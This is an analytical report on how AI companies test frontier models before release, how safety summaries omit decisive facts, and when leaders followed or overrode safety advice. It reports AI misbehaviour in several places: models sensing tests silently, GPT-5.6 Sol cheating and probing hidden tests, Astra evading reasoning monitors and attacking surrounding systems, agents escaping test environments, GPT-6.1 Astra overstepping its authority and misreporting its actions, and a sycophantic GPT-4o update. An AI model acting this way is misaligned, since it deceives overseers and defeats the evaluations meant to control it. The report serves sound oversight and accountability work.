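Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did. But further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. A summary reporting only that the model mentioned testing less often would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

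METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid its misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more worrying tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a summary that reports no misbehaviour is reassuring only if it also explains why the testers would have found any.

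Under time pressure, Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation.

### Three accurate summaries of the same results

AISI's figures are for Mythos Preview and METR's are for GPT-5.6 Sol. But suppose that one model had produced both sets of results, and that its safety team had only two sentences in which to brief the chief executive. The team could write:

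On METR's standard scoring, the model's time horizon is about 11 hours, roughly the same as a competitor's model released in February. It failed to take over a small simulated company network in seven of ten attempts.

Both sentences are true, and they point towards general release. But they omit that no earlier model had completed the attack. With that fact included, three successes look like a new danger, and an executive would probably want to restrict access.

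The team could also write:

> The model is the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, an attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

This summary supports a limited release, perhaps to security professionals who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses. It leaves out that the test network had no defenders. An executive who knew that might decide that organisations with good security could defend themselves, and release the model to more users with some monitoring.

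Or the team could write:

METR could not produce a robust time horizon because the model cheated, and METR's estimates range from 11 hours to more than 270. In some tasks, the model used exploits to find out about hidden tests.

This summary makes a strong case for holding the model back until someone can measure it. But it omits METR's conclusion, based on other evidence, that the model was not significantly beyond others already available. That conclusion would weaken the case for waiting.

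All three summaries would pass a fact-check. The bias comes from which facts the team included, so the chief executive could detect it only by knowing what the team had left out.

### What outside reviewers found

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published results without explaining how the results led to their verdicts. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 was close to the threshold of being able to help novices create biological threats but still below it. Yet o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not explain why those results showed that the model was below the threshold, or what result would have changed its verdict.

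He also found that Anthropic had said it considered one biology test saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no longer a valid way to rule out danger, but for Claude 4 it neither repeated this caveat nor mentioned having made it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include how uncertain a score is, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. It also covers whether a company reports notable disagreements over what the results mean, which few other checklists for developers include. The standard measures how well a company describes its tests, so a badly designed test with a thorough write-up could do well.

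Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one company and seven by none. No company gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

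Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. That comparison showed steady improvement, but not how the model compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the comparison was inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. An executive who knew the model was at least as good as an expert would probably make a different decision from one who knew only that it was better than the company's last model.

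The researchers sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They warned that three system cards from one season might not represent the industry. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they did not study newer cards.

Most of the evaluation reports reviewed in *Audit Cards* (2025) also omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without those details, a chief executive can't tell whether "external testers found no problem" means the testers spent six weeks with the model without its safeguards or an afternoon with the public version.

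METR's 2026 reviews are newer and drew on some private evidence. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which Anthropic's leaders could not have known when they approved the release.

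These reviews do show progress since Stein-Perlman's post. Anthropic had explained that its verdict on research rested mainly on a staff survey and had published the original answers, which gave METR something specific to criticise. A company that only asserts its model is below the threshold is harder to challenge.

### Does the need for brevity excuse the omissions?

Companies can reasonably defend leaving details out of the summary. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system card for those models is 319 pages long. No chief executive can read that much for every launch, and a list of every caveat would bury the important ones. Companies have safety experts weigh the evidence so that executives don't have to repeat their work. Some details could also help an attacker, so they shouldn't circulate widely.

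This justifies cutting most of the 319 pages. An executive doesn't need the grading method for every biology question. But the facts that would change the decision usually take little space. In the example of the three summaries, they fit in one sentence: no earlier model had completed the attack, the network had no defenders, and METR thought the model was close to existing ones.

In its Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of its survey participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which had objected to the miscounted answer, proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR's sentence has 30 words to Anthropic's 13, but it includes the missing answer and the follow-up conversations. It also makes clear that participants counted under "none" could still have had substantial doubt.

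Long reports don't guarantee good summaries either. Anthropic's full card included the 11, 3 and 2 split, but 172 pages after the statement that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job. An executive who reads "none of the 16" has little reason to ask what five of them said first, though a good briefing may bring it out.

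## What happens when the launch date comes before the tests are finished?

Testing comes near the end of a model's development, so when training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, the safety staff have less time to test. If a company plans four weeks of testing and the model arrives three weeks late, the staff have one week to produce the same report.

Testers can save time by dropping the slowest tests, such as laboratory studies and sessions with specialists, or by repeating each test fewer times. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. If testers give it ten attempts, there is about an 11% chance that they could truthfully report that the model never succeeded. If they give it only three attempts, the chance rises to about 51%.

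When the launch date is close, staff may test an unfinished version of the model and assume that the final one will behave the same way. Reviewers also have less time to read the results, so they send fewer questions back to the testers. An open question can look settled by the time it reaches the company's leaders. A tester may write "we haven't found this ability yet", and someone summarizing the results may change that to "no evidence of this ability". Under a precautionary rule, an unfinished test should count against the model, but applying that rule could delay the launch.

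### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its 2023 Preparedness Framework. The *Washington Post* reported that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because they feared retaliation. They said some of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

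A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed but speaking for the team, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had seen that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the process, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. He recalled, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

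OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

OpenAI and its critics agree that the tests took one week but disagree about whether that was enough. Even the critics had expected the model to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

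The fallback plan was sensible in that it let leaders act on a warning without missing the launch date. But it only worked if the tests found something, and hurried tests are more likely to miss a problem. The advisory group also had less time, so it couldn't have made up for that. The scorecard wouldn't have helped either, because a "low" rating looks the same whether testing took one week or three months.

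Two former employees have described similar pressure under their own names, though neither was talking specifically about that week. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control highly advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before the tests. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati was often stuck between her research and technical teams and commercial teams eager to release products.

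OpenAI did not publish an account of the tests until about three months after the launch. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, reports that outside testers worked with versions from various stages of training between early March and late June. The outside work began two months before the launch, which supports Held's claim that OpenAI tested the model extensively, but it continued for more than a month afterwards. Some of the later testing may have concerned the features that OpenAI had held back, in which case it was on time.

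### The dispute over persuasion

In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Early findings, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. The sources said a fuller analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI disputed this.

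In the August system card, OpenAI graded GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, the highest grade that the 2023 release rule allowed, and "low" in the other three areas. The phrase "exceeded internal standards" could mean that the later analysis put the model at "high", in which case OpenAI had broken its own rule and the published grade was wrong. It could also mean that the analysis only moved the model from "low" to "medium", in which case the launch was within the rules and the first result was too optimistic. To tell which, an outsider would need the dated analysis, with the grades staff gave before and after the launch.

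A similar result today wouldn't breach any limit, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune (2025) that the revised framework was "another example of the technology sector's hubris". There is no public evidence that the argument over GPT-4o led to the change.

### Anthropic's late evaluations

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had missed a testing deadline set by the first version of its policy, which required the company to test its models for the next level of danger every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective training computation. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to hurry their testing to meet a launch date.

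A three-day overrun matters little when the interval is three months. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that some elicitation techniques were missing, which could have mattered more because they affect the score. Letting a model try a task several times takes longer, so staff on a deadline have a reason to skip it, whether or not that was the reason at Anthropic.

Anthropic's second policy, issued that month, lengthened the interval to six months, which gave staff more time for each round but left longer gaps between full assessments. Staff still faced time pressure around launches, and in 2026 it led them to have Claude Opus 4.6 repair the software used to test it.

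### From months to days

In April 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI promised more time for testing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut it. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had days to test the newest models, compared with several months before. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3, a model due out within weeks, had less than a week.

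OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation makes many tests faster. A computer can ask a model thousands of biology questions and mark the answers in hours, so a shorter schedule could include as much of that kind of testing as a longer one. But people have to write the questions first, and they need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI could fairly answer that GPT-4 was unfamiliar, and that testers of later models already knew where to look.

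Automating tests has probably become less effective since 2025 as a way to finish them before launch. Newer models score near the maximum on many of the automated tests, so companies now rely more on expert judgement and long projects, which automating the old tests does little to shorten.

### Testing one version and releasing another

The same *Financial Times* report said that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, rather than on the version it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI said its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

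Test results from an earlier version of a model may still hold for a newer one, but it isn't safe to assume so. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, finished a simulated attack that the earlier one had never completed. Changes in behaviour can also be easy to miss. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* recounts that the company later conceded its testing of general behaviour had been less robust.

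OpenAI's two replies are also in tension. If automated tests are now quick, staff could rerun them on the final model and publish both sets of scores. Matching scores would support the claim that the checkpoint and the final model are basically identical, at least for the abilities tested. They would not show whether specialists who spent weeks with the checkpoint would have learned something new from the final model.

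A third complaint concerned OpenAI's 2023 promise to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse. This work is hard to speed up because staff have to collect examples, train the model and then test it again. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done such testing only to a limited extent, using an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that companies that skip these tests may underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI said that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of testing and that it was confident in its methods.

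Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but there were eight of them, and OpenAI accepted that its testing took less time and didn't deny testing earlier versions. As with GPT-4o, the dispute is over whether the shortcuts affected the findings.

### A safety report that arrived after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety but hadn't published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Google planned to publish one when the model became generally available.

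A late report doesn't mean that the tests were late. Google may have finished them before March and spent the next three weeks writing the report. But nobody outside the company could check that, and the public would have seen a model with no card either way. A company that publishes on launch day at least commits itself to results that it can't quietly improve.

Google's explanation relied heavily on calling the model "experimental." Ordinary people could use the model, so the label didn't protect them from any danger it posed. Google DeepMind was among the companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 on safety testing and public transparency. A company that can release a model widely and call it an experiment can delay its report indefinitely without openly breaking such a promise.

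OpenAI took much longer to publish its GPT-4o card than Google took to publish its own, and xAI released Grok 4 without a card at all. Late publication also makes it harder for safety staff to ask for a delay. If the public report had to be ready on launch day, they could point to an unfinished section as a visible reason to wait, but when it can follow weeks later, the company can launch and have them fill in the gap afterwards.

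### What David Robinson alleges

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

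His main allegation is that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he thinks it needs. He traced this to iterative deployment, the company's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

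In an NPR interview a week later, which WBOI published in full as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said the practice had worked well for chatbots. In his view, it no longer works because AI agents now take actions in the world, and the need for rigour and redundancy is much greater than it was even a few months ago. He compared AI development with commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks catch the mistake. For a release recommendation, the equivalent would be a second team with enough time to repeat the first team's most important tests.

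Robinson also gave a reason why the problem persists. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, citing Business Insider, reports that he considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing the next system that they had very little time for large reforms. That fits the public record from 2024 onwards. After the GPT-4o launch, the preparedness team's representative said the team was rethinking its whole way of working, but eleven months later the *Financial Times* reported shorter tests.

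His allegations fall well short of misconduct. In the NPR interview he names no launch that OpenAI rushed and no test that it cut short. In the passages of the essay that Reuters, Mint and others quote, he doesn't accuse anyone of changing a result, misleading the leaders or releasing a model against advice, or say that the 12 safety reports were inaccurate. He cites serious failures in which agents escaped their test environments or got round limits on internet access, but these happened during development, so they are weak evidence of whether staff had enough time before a particular release. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* also quotes him as writing that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". His complaint is about culture, and it could apply even to a company that follows every rule in its framework.

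Few people were better placed than Robinson to judge the pace, because he had led the work himself. He spoke under his own name within days of leaving, and he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, which makes a personal grievance less likely. He has disclosed that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but he says the decision to speak was his own. He has not discussed particular launches, perhaps because he knows of no bad case or because he owes OpenAI confidentiality about the ones he knows.

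OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A spokesperson added that the company was working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same week, so it does hold models back. But this doesn't address Robinson's point about the launches that go ahead, or whether staff have time to do them carefully.

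### The evidence that would decide it

By November 2026, OpenAI had also added reviews at each stage of a model's life, which it says slow its releases. These could leave staff with less to do in the final week, because they will have already tested the model several times during development. But those tests cover earlier versions, so they help only if staff still have time to check the final one.

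A short log for each launch would show whether they do. It would record when leaders set the launch date, when testers received the final version, and when the Safety Advisory Group received its report. It would also list any planned tests that staff had not finished. Companies already have this information, and most of it would not help an attacker or a competitor once the model was out.

Dates alone wouldn't show whether a short test was good enough. To find out, a company would have to repeat the tests on the released version after launch, without a deadline, and see whether the verdict changed. This is roughly what the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources say happened with GPT-4o's persuasion grade. One confirmed case of a model moving from below a threshold to above it would be strong evidence for the critics, but the companies would need a longer record to make their case. Even if repeat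 tests had confirmed the verdict on all 12 launches that Robinson oversaw, the chance of a wrong verdict at each launch could still be as high as about one in five, at the 95% confidence level.

It would also help to know why launch dates move. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying Astra out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace human defenders. In that case the company already had alarming evidence. A harder case would be one where staff had found nothing alarming but wanted two more weeks to finish testing.

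## When have leaders followed safety advice, and when have they not?

Even when staff have enough time to test a model, leaders can reject their advice. In a few known cases, leaders released a product despite reviewers' doubts, and in a few others they delayed or limited a model for safety reasons. Journalists have described what Google's reviewers wrote about the chatbot Bard in 2023. For most later decisions, outsiders have only the company's announcement, which rarely includes who gave the advice.

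### Google's Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the *New York Times*, whose 2023 article Communications Today republished in full as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed Google's attitude. At a meeting, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who review its advanced technology that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, whose Responsible Innovation group checked products against Google's AI principles, told her staff in a recording the newspaper reviewed that some of the executives had replied that they would maintain safety standards.

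Google had already begun to loosen its standards. It scored its products for readiness in several categories, and in December 2022 Gennai told her group that some scores could be lower than before. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg reported this, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, in an article that Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

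Google then asked employees to try Bard. According to screenshots and workers cited by Bloomberg, one tester found that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message calling the chatbot "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

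In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the *New York Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai answered both reports under her own name. She told the *New York Times* that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers' job did not include saying whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had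 limited the release because of these internal debates.

Gennai's two statements are consistent with each other, and in neither does she deny removing the recommendation. If both are accurate, the senior leaders received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, but not the reviewers' conclusion that Bard should wait. Managers often correct their staff's drafts, and some of the reviewers' assumptions may have been wrong. But an executive who reads a list of risks without a recommendation will probably assume that the reviewers thought the risks were manageable. It isn't clear whether any of the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the launch. The accounts also conflict on whether the final document made Bard look safer or more dangerous, and only comparing the two versions could settle that.

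Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, about six weeks before Bard, is a weaker example of leaders overriding safety advice. Ethicists and other employees had warned in documents written ten months before Bard's launch that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees told the *New York Times* that Microsoft did not consistently follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. The *New York Times* did not report that anyone had formally advised against the launch. Microsoft's leaders went ahead despite general warnings, as is common with new products, whereas Google's reviewers had judged a particular product unready.

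### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's expert testers gave much vaguer advice about an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

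OpenAI traced the problem to how it rewards a model during training, when it scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

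Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it.

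OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' unease but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The post-mortem doesn't identify who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in it, since the Preparedness Framework covers neither sycophancy nor most smaller updates. OpenAI's other safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The expert testers could therefore raise doubts about the model's personality but had no formal way to stop the launch.

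The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user data overrule the expert testers. The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that it is hard to work out what is wrong with a slightly odd model, and that relying on impressions feels risky when other measurements look fine.

Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and expert testers feel uneasy about every flawed update and one good update in five. An update that makes them uneasy then has only about a 36% chance of being flawed, so cancelling every such update would usually be a mistake. But a 36% chance of a serious flaw easily justifies another week of testing, particularly for a product that many people consult about personal problems. The post-mortem describes a choice between launching and withholding the update, and doesn't mention whether anyone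 suggested a short delay to investigate.

Better tests might not have solved the problem either. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former OpenAI safety tester agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asks what those tests would have shown. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes partial explanations from two other OpenAI staff. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company had not allowed enough nuance in using user feedback, and the model designer Aidan McLaughlin blamed the instructions that accompanied the launch.

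OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data look good. The promise gave staff a stronger position than they had in April. It also gave outsiders a standard for judging later launches, although they would need to know what the testers said to apply it.

### GPT-6 Astra

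When OpenAI decided how to release Astra in September 2026, it had direct evidence from testing of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a widely used, well-protected web browser. Experts could supervise for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several unknown flaws and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised they had given it a version without some of the usual defences, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

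Some evidence supported a lower rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from its training data. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited these results to keep Astra at High. Instead, it relied on its own experts' tests and chose the stricter label.

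The public can't tell who recommended releasing Astra. When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, it added that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase is the test the Safety Advisory Group uses, and OpenAI's framework normally calls for a recommendation from the group, so it probably gave one. But the group isn't mentioned in that announcement, in the 7 August announcement explaining OpenAI's precautionary finding, or in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September.

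OpenAI made Astra broadly available but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities. The standard version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got full access first. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name, according to a company spokesperson in Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). Others would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

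Without seeing the group's advice, outsiders can't tell whether leaders followed it, because the announcement would read the same either way. Leaders followed the advice if the group proposed a general release with limits on hacking, but rejected part of it if the group wanted the whole model limited to trusted users until Daybreak Blue was ready.

The reasons for the delay were also mixed. The spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was some weeks late because OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face breach and then taken extra time to make the launch safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman explained the August pause on X by recalling the company's promise to act if it felt that abilities were outpacing safety work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need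 to slow down. The recent, embarrassing breach and outside pressure could have caused the same delay even without a recommendation from safety staff.

OpenAI reported that securing its research environments had brought great cost and delays. It did not restart its largest paused training run until 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Limiting the hacking features may have cost less, because the company also sells its models for defensive security work. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards those sales as a critical source of revenue. Restricting access keeps the strongest features away from criminals while still offering them to some of the customers most likely to pay for them.

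OpenAI released Astra with known weaknesses in one of its safeguards, which monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. It argued that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

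Some of the evidence for that second claim weakened after launch. On 1 September, OpenAI highlighted a test, designed after the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Leaders may have seen these caveats before the launch, but the public had seen only the results without them.

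### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known example of a company holding back a finished model because of how it behaved. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had decided not to, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

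According to Mint, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the *Wall Street Journal* did not report which ones or by how much. The model had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

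The evidence concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended the hold, since it reviews safeguards against misalignment, or leaders could have acted on a report from Jain's department that the model had failed its tests. In the statements the press quoted, Jain explained the standard but did not say who had applied it. The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

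OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay the release. Companies don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a cautious product manager might have delayed it too. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. A few days earlier, it had stopped training and testing its most capable models with outside tools after a different model evaded limits on its internet access. It had also announced that its agents had visited US government websites. Releasing a less obedient model in October would have been hard to defend. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but the decision is a poor test of what leaders would do when safety advice to wait conflicts with strong commercial reasons to launch.

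Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI has since issued a system card for one of those versions, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who recommend holding a model back usually want time to fix it, so a later release would be consistent with their advice if results on the two failed evaluations improved. OpenAI could show the improvement by naming those evaluations and publishing the scores for all three versions.

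### Claude Mythos Preview, Muse and other delays

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network. Anthropic's capability thresholds have covered weapons and AI research, not hacking, so the model's hacking ability would not have required a restriction. If that ability was the reason, Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement to go beyond the company's written policy. The restriction alone doesn't show whether staff asked for it or for something stricter.

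Meta delayed a Muse model, but its rules leave open who made that decision and why. Its preparedness reports explain decisions to deploy, and it hasn't promised one for a model it delays. Outsiders can read why Meta thought Muse Spark was safe enough, but they have no similar document about the delay. The executives who approve Meta's releases may have withheld approval, but the decision could also have come from the chief executive or from a product team that wasn't ready.

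Altman gave a safety reason for an earlier delay. On 12 July 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI would postpone its open-weight model, due the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that this was the second postponement. Extra testing matters more before an open-weight release because OpenAI can't recall published weights. Altman didn't say whether testers had found something alarming or had asked for more time.

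In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that staff had objected on safety and mental health grounds, that the age-checking system made too many errors, and that advisers had feared the feature could become a "suicide coach". It also reports that investors had objected and that OpenAI wanted to move away from consumer products. The account is secondhand, from an outlet that has since closed, and it concerns a product feature rather than a new model. If it is accurate, the safety staff got what they wanted, but the business case for the feature had also weakened.

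### Why these cases give no rate

The share of known cases in which leaders overrode safety advice would be a misleading estimate of how often they do it, because overrides become public in different ways from cases where leaders followed the advice.

| Case | What leaders did | How it became public | What is known about the formal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (2020) | Held it back | Unnamed sources | Nothing specific |
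| Bard (2023) | Released it as an experiment | Unnamed sources and documents, then a named manager's reply | Two reviewers advised blocking it |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Released it, then withdrew it | OpenAI's post-mortem, after users had seen the problem | Testers had doubts; the Safety Advisory Group was probably not involved |
| Open-weight model (2025) | Delayed it | Altman's post | Not stated |
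| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Restricted access | The company | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Released it with limits on hacking | OpenAI's announcements | No body named in the announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Held it back | Press report, with OpenAI's head of safety systems on the record | Failed a safety standard; adviser not named |
| Muse (2026) | Delayed it | The company | Not stated |

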